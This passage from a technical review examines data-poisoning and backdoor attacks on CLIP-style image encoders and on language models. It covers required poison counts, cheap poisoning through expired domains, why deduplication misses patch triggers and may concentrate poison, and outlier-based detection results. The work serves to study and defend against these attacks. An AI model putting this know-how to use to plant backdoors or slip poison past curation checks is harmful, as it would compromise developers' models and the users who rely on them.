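| Conceptual Captions | 3 million | 0.01 | 1,500 |
| YFCC subset | 15 million | 0.002 | 7,500 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | 0.000075 | 200,000 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.05 per cent, the patch attack on MoCo v2 failed with about 65 images, while the one on CLIP succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time with 1,500. Poisoning rates from small datasets are therefore an unreliable guide to web-scale training. In a dataset of 400 million, treating 0.05 per cent as safe would mean accepting 200,000 poisoned samples. A 1 per cent attack on CIFAR-10 also doesn't show that an attacker needs 4 million samples to poison CLIP.

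The CTRL experiments showed that the share of the target class an attacker has to mark at a given rate also depends on the number of classes. In a web dataset, fewer than 1 per cent of the pictures may show the target, in which case the attacker could not reach a rate of 1 per cent by marking existing pictures of it.

### Larger encoders and language models

Developers who collect more data usually also train larger models, which may be easier to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis never managed to backdoor an encoder with 1 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. With 5 million parameters, some models had a z-score of 5.4 and others only 0.3, although the training setup was the same. With 30 million, every score was between 5.1 and 5.9.

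The larger encoders were also more accurate, so the attack may have failed on the smaller ones for the same reason it failed on half-trained BYOL encoders, whose features were not yet good enough to support a backdoor. The cause matters little to a developer, who wouldn't want a weak encoder anyway. Carlini and Terzis varied model size and dataset size separately, so their results don't show whether a larger encoder can make up for a lower poisoning rate.

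Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of test on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every size, although the poison made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The attack did not work with 100 documents.

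Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. The attack remained about equally effective over this fourfold range, even though model size stayed the same.

These results make a near-constant count more plausible for CLIP, but they can't establish it. A language model learns to continue a text, and the poisoned documents contain the text it should write after the trigger. CLIP learns by comparing pairs within a batch, and image-only encoders have no text target. In a separate experiment, the language models needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell in the same batch, which may be relevant to the large batches of web-scale training. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of training steps containing poison matters as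 well as the number of poisoned samples.

### The cost of reaching a web-scale dataset

The protection from dilution also depends on how many samples an attacker can plant. Carlini and Terzis assumed between about 100 and 10,000 images, but later work suggests that an attacker could plant more. Web-scale datasets are typically lists of links, and each developer downloads the images afresh. If the domain behind some of the links has expired, whoever buys it can choose what later developers download from those links.

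Huang and colleagues, citing the 2024 study *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, report that an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of such a dataset in this way for 10 US dollars. Even if the true cost were several times higher, most attackers could afford it.

Carlini and Terzis's backdoor needed only 0.01 per cent of the training data to be poisoned, so an attacker with this kind of access might succeed even if success depends on the proportion of poisoned data. However, the captions are stored with the links, so someone who buys a domain can replace the pictures but not the text. Only pairs whose captions already suit the target class would be useful against CLIP.

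## 2021 to 2026: what deduplication and outlier filtering remove

Dataset builders can guard against swapped pictures by publishing a fingerprint of each image along with its link. *DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) did this for a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, built for a competition in choosing training data for CLIP. Anyone who downloads the pool later can discard images that no longer match their fingerprints. The fingerprints don't help if an image already carried a trigger when the builders first downloaded it. Such an image still has to get through the dataset's automatic cleaning, much of which looks for duplicates.

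### Identical files, edited copies and similar pictures

The simplest check finds exact copies, meaning files with the same contents or links with the same address, but misses pictures that a website has resized, compressed or cropped. To find these near-duplicates, dataset builders use a copy-detection network, which gives similar embeddings to edited versions of one picture but not to different pictures, even if they both show cats. When Gadre and colleagues set thresholds so that nine in ten flagged images were true copies, a copy-detection network found 80 per cent of the copies in a standard test, while CLIP found 2 per cent.

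Semantic deduplication looks for pictures with nearly the same content. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, give the example of a product photograph that several shopping sites show with different margins or colours. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute an embedding of every image with an existing CLIP model, and sort the embeddings into 50,000 clusters.
2. Within each cluster, treat two images as duplicates if their cosine similarity is at least $1-\varepsilon$.
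3. From each group of duplicates, keep the image least similar to the cluster's centre and delete the others.

The method ignores captions. On 440 million pairs from LAION, a public web dataset, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.07 removed 37 per cent of the data without lowering CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.124 removed half the data and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. At higher values, the method increasingly deletes pictures that only show the same kind of thing, such as two different golden retrievers in different parks.

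### What the large datasets check for

Gadre and colleagues removed only pairs with the same address and the same caption, so identical images at different addresses stay in the pool. They used the copy-detection network to remove near-duplicates of test images, not copies within the pool. In a separate experiment, they removed copies from a training set, but this gave about the same accuracy as their usual filter alone. That filter keeps the 30 per cent of pairs whose image and caption match best according to an existing CLIP model. Builders of later datasets can add stricter checks. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), for example, describes a competition entry that used near-duplicate and semantic deduplication. For LAION, Abbas and colleagues mention only a check for repeated addresses.

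Image-only datasets have used stronger checks. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta prepared the training data for an encoder that learns partly by matching views. Meta started with 1.3 billion web images and linked near neighbours whose copy-detection embeddings had a similarity above 0.6. Keeping one image from each linked group left 1.1 billion, and removing images close to the evaluation datasets left 744 million. From these, Meta selected the images that resembled pictures in ImageNet and other curated collections, which gave a final dataset of 142 million.

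For its successor, *DINOv3* (2025), Meta sorted 17 billion Instagram images into a hierarchy of clusters and sampled evenly across them. This produced 1.7 billion images, the largest part of the dataset. The even sampling was meant to balance the data, but it should also thin out large groups of copies. Both recipes remain in use. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) followed the DINOv2 recipe to reduce 2 billion images to 161 million, and *SigLino* (2025) used hierarchical clustering to reduce 2.3 billion to 200 million.

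Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, warn that automated curation gives attackers several ways in because it draws on large amounts of unvetted data. The builders of these datasets did not test their checks on poisoned data, so the effect on either kind of attack has to be inferred from how the checks work.

### One lorry with many captions, many pictures with one patch

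In targeted poisoning, the attacker might pair one photograph of a lorry with 20 captions about basketball. Deduplication that compares images keeps only one of the 20 pairs. If captions average out as sketched earlier, the remaining caption ties the photograph to the concept of basketball much less firmly than many varied captions would.

In a backdoor attack, the marked pictures share only the checkerboard, about half a per cent of each image, so an image-level check finds nothing to remove. The table shows what each check should do:

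| Check | One photograph, many captions | Many photographs, one patch |
|---|---|---|
| Same address and same caption | Keeps every pair | Keeps every pair |
| Same address | Keeps copies at different addresses | Keeps every pair |
| Copy detection | Keeps one pair | Keeps nearly every pair |
| Semantic, with a clean encoder | Keeps one pair | Keeps nearly every pair |

The first row is the DataComp rule. It would not stop even the simplest targeted poisoning, because the captions differ. Carlini and Terzis argue that an adversary can always evade duplicate detectors, which developers designed to remove noise, not to provide security.

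A copy detector could still remove some backdoor images by accident. If the attacker added the patch to a beach photograph that is also in the dataset unpatched, the two versions are near-duplicates, and the deduplication rule determines which one is kept. Gadre and colleagues, in their experiment with training-set copies, kept the version that best matched its caption, which would favour the original over a patched copy with a false caption. SemDeDup keeps the least typical version, which might be the patched one.

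The CLIP filter probably removes more falsely captioned images than deduplication does, since a picture of a beach is a poor match for a caption about basketball. Marked pictures of bananas with true captions should pass the filter easily.

Semantic deduplication might remove more of the marked images if its own encoder had the backdoor, though this is an inference that nobody appears to have tested. A clean encoder should place the marked beach near other beaches and the marked bus near other buses. But in the poisoned model of Carlini and Terzis, two images with the checkerboard had an average similarity of 0.78. That is below the 0.876 threshold at which SemDeDup removed half of LAION, but some pairs would probably exceed it, and a lower threshold would remove most of the marked images. Developers normally use an encoder trained on other data, and that encoder is unlikely to have learned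 the trigger.

Deduplication may also concentrate the poison, which is again an inference. If a check removes a share $r$ of the clean pairs and none of the poisoned ones, then for small poisoning rates

$$\text{new poisoning rate} \approx \frac{\text{old poisoning rate}}{1-r}$$

Removing half of 3 million pairs, but none of the 300 poisoned ones, would raise the poisoning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent. As with dilution, the effect depends partly on what the developer holds fixed. The model would process each poisoned pair as often as before if the number of passes over the data were fixed, as in Abbas and colleagues' work, but twice as often if the total number of samples processed were fixed, as in the DataComp competition.

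Selecting images that resemble a curated collection could further increase the share of poisoned images. Marked Rottweiler images still look like the Rottweiler images in ImageNet, so the DINOv2 recipe might select many of them while discarding about nine tenths of the original pool.

### 798 birthday cakes

Repetition can cause trouble without an attacker, as the birthday-cake pictures in Conceptual Captions suggest. Huang and colleagues found them by training a model on the unpoisoned pairs, ranking the images by how isolated their embeddings were, and inspecting the most isolated ones by hand. Besides the 798 cakes, which all had the same caption, they found placeholders saying that an image was no longer available, still paired with the missing picture's caption.

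Their evidence for an accidental trigger was that patterns optimised to match the cake caption succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on two models. One of the models was trained on CC12M, and they did not count the cakes in that dataset.

An optimised pattern can also fool a model with no backdoor, so a control experiment used "a photo of great white shark" as the target. Its two runs succeeded 45.4 and 13.1 per cent of the time. The control was not quite fair, because the search for the cake pattern started from a picture of a birthday cake that covered the whole photograph, while the searches for the shark pattern started from random values. If the final pattern still contains a large, recognisable cake, a model that matches it to a caption about birthday cakes is partly correct.

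A natural backdoor remains plausible, but it would differ from a planted one. A planted trigger appears on unrelated pictures, so the encoder has to distinguish it from the rest of each picture. The birthday pictures are similar as a whole, and the encoder may have learned to recognise the entire cake.

Abbas and colleagues found larger groups of copies in LAION, with about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag in one cluster and 318,000 of an "image not found" icon in another. Each group makes up about 0.07 per cent of the 440 million pairs, twice the share of the birthday cakes. The flag's captions are probably about the EU, so a strong association would be correct. The icon's captions presumably describe whatever images were missing, so the encoder would have no single concept to connect with the icon. Repetition should therefore be most harmful when both the picture and the caption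 repeat.

Deduplication works better on the cake pictures than on a planted patch. Judging by the caption, the pictures probably show different numbers. If so, exact deduplication would miss many of them, but semantic deduplication should leave only a few.

The obvious test is to remove the copies, retrain the model and see whether the same pattern still works. Huang and colleagues do not report running this test, and no later study appears to have run it. Huang and colleagues may already have had models on which to test the recovered pattern, because they retrained CLIP several times after removing the most isolated tenth of a poisoned dataset, and that tenth probably included most of the cakes.

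### Images with few close neighbours

The ranking that exposed the cakes comes from Huang and colleagues' method for detecting poison. They train CLIP on the untrusted data and compute all the embeddings. They then measure the distance from each image to its 16th nearest neighbour among the images and captions in a random batch of 2,048 pairs. A clean photograph of a dog usually has many similar pictures nearby. At a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent, a batch contains only 0.2 marked images on average, so a marked image's nearest neighbours are almost always clean. They are also far away, because the trigger has moved the marked image's embedding.

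Some parts of the embedding space are naturally emptier than others, so a second score compares an image's distance with those of its neighbours. With $d_k(q)$ for the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) is

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,\text{neighbours of }q} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where the sum covers the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$. If, with invented numbers, the distance is 0.9 for a marked image and 0.6 for each of its neighbours, the score is 1.5. A clean image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. A refinement called DAO also takes account of how many dimensions the data occupy around each neighbour, but its results are nearly the same.

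The table shows, in percentages, how well SLOF detected different attacks. The AUC is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Images with the patch and false captions made up 0.01 per cent of the data for the ResNet-50 and 0.1 per cent for the vision transformer. Poisoned images made up 0.07 per cent of the data for the patch with true captions and 0.1 per cent for the other attacks.

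| Attack | ResNet-50, attack success | ResNet-50, AUC | Transformer, attack success | Transformer, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 96.4 |
| Patch, true captions | 95.0 | 97.1 | 19.0 | 71.5 |
| Periodic pattern | 67.3 | 99.7 | 82.9 | 97.3 |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 75.9 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| WaNet | 83.8 | 99.9 | 12.2 | 96.6 |
| Three triggers, three targets | 74.7 | 98.7 | 36.2 | 86.2 |

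Detection was weakest for the patch with true captions on the transformer. That attack mostly failed, but the true captions explain the low AUC better than the failure does, because WaNet failed even more clearly on the transformer and SLOF still detected it well. Training leaves a marked banana image with a caption about bananas among other banana images, whereas a false caption pulls a marked beach image away from other beach images.

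A high AUC can still mean many false alarms when poison is rare. When SLOF caught 95 per cent of the marked images on the ResNet-50, it also flagged 0.25 per cent of the clean images (about 6,000) with false captions and 11.2 per cent (about 260,000) with true ones. On the transformer with true captions, the same detection rate meant flagging 79 per cent of the clean images. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the dataset with a ResNet-50 and then training any other encoder on the result.

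Existing methods did worse. One that looks for samples with unusually low loss, as in supervised training, scored 27.9 per cent on the ResNet-50 patch attack, so it ranked most marked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

### Removing a tenth of the data

False alarms matter less if the developer can do without the discarded images. Huang and colleagues removed the 10 per cent of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new ResNet-50 on the rest. The patch attack's success rate fell to 0 whether the captions were false or true, and accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most one percentage point across all the attacks. For the patch with false captions, they discarded about 230,000 pairs to remove about 230 poisoned ones. They attribute the small effect on accuracy to the many useless images in the dataset, such as the placeholders.

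The detector does not have to find every marked image. When the marked images had true captions, it probably missed a little over 5 per cent of the roughly 1,600, and the 80 to 100 or so that remained were evidently too few to create a backdoor. The same attack succeeded 19.9 per cent of the time against SafeCLIP, which keeps suspicious pairs away from the CLIP loss.

After filtering, an attack that used a colour filter as its trigger still succeeded 9.6 per cent of the time, and the attack with three triggers and three targets succeeded 15.0 per cent of the time. Adding a loss that matches similar images during retraining reduced both rates to 0.3 per cent or less.

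Detection takes about 15 minutes on four GPUs, compared with 11 hours for one of the older methods. But it needs a model already trained on the poisoned data, and the developer then has to train a second one. For a dataset the size of OpenAI's, training twice would be expensive.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and adds the outlier score to the training loss to keep the score low. The detector still found the poison, with an AUC of 100 per cent for SLOF. But this attacker controls the training, so the test doesn't show what someone could achieve by choosing the poisoned images more carefully.

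### Overlap in SimCLR, outliers in CLIP

These results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, who found that marked images in contrastive encoders overlap with the target class and that methods made for supervised networks rarely separate them. The two groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Li and colleagues looked at the images nearest to the target class and found that many carried the trigger, while Huang and colleagues measured how far each image is from its neighbours. A marked image can be closer to the target class than to any other class and still be farther from the target images than they are from each other.

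Density also exposed the marked images in SimCLR, but there they were unusually close together, so Li and colleagues' clustering program could remove most of them. At their poisoning rate of 1 per cent, each marked image was one of hundreds, whereas at 0.01 per cent, a marked image in one of Huang and colleagues' batches is usually the only one.

The poisoning rate cannot be the whole explanation. When Huang and colleagues raised the rate of the patch attack on CLIP to 5 per cent, the AUC stayed at 99.9 per cent for SLOF and 100 per cent for the plain distance. At that rate a batch contains about 100 marked images, more than enough to supply all 16 nearest neighbours of a marked image. For the distance score to work so well, marked images would have to lie farther from each other than clean images do from their neighbours, which is hard to reconcile with the tight cluster in the map of the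 embeddings. SLOF's AUC did not drop until the rate reached 10 per cent, when it fell to 63 per cent, and counting 256 neighbours instead of 16 restored it to almost 100 per cent.

The captions probably account for more of the difference. In most of the CLIP attacks, the marked pictures show varied subjects, and false captions pull them towards a concept they don't contain. In Li and colleagues' image-only attacks, every marked picture shows an aeroplane, and the encoder uses its ordinary features to match the two views. CLIP with true captions lies between the two, and its poison was also harder to detect. Yet the ResNet-50 still separated it with an AUC of 97.1 per cent, so true captions alone are not enough to hide the poison.

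The type of trigger seems to matter less. A periodic pattern was hard to separate in SimCLR, but SLOF detected one almost perfectly in CLIP with false captions on the ResNet-50. The datasets also differ. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small pictures, while Conceptual Captions covers much of what people photograph.

None of these studies ran the same detector on both kinds of training. A researcher could apply SLOF to a SimCLR encoder trained on marked aeroplanes, first at 1 per cent poisoning and then at the lowest rate that still produces a backdoor. If the marked images became isolated as the rate fell, their rarity would explain most of the disagreement between the studies. If they stayed among the clean aeroplanes, the captions would be the more likely explanation.
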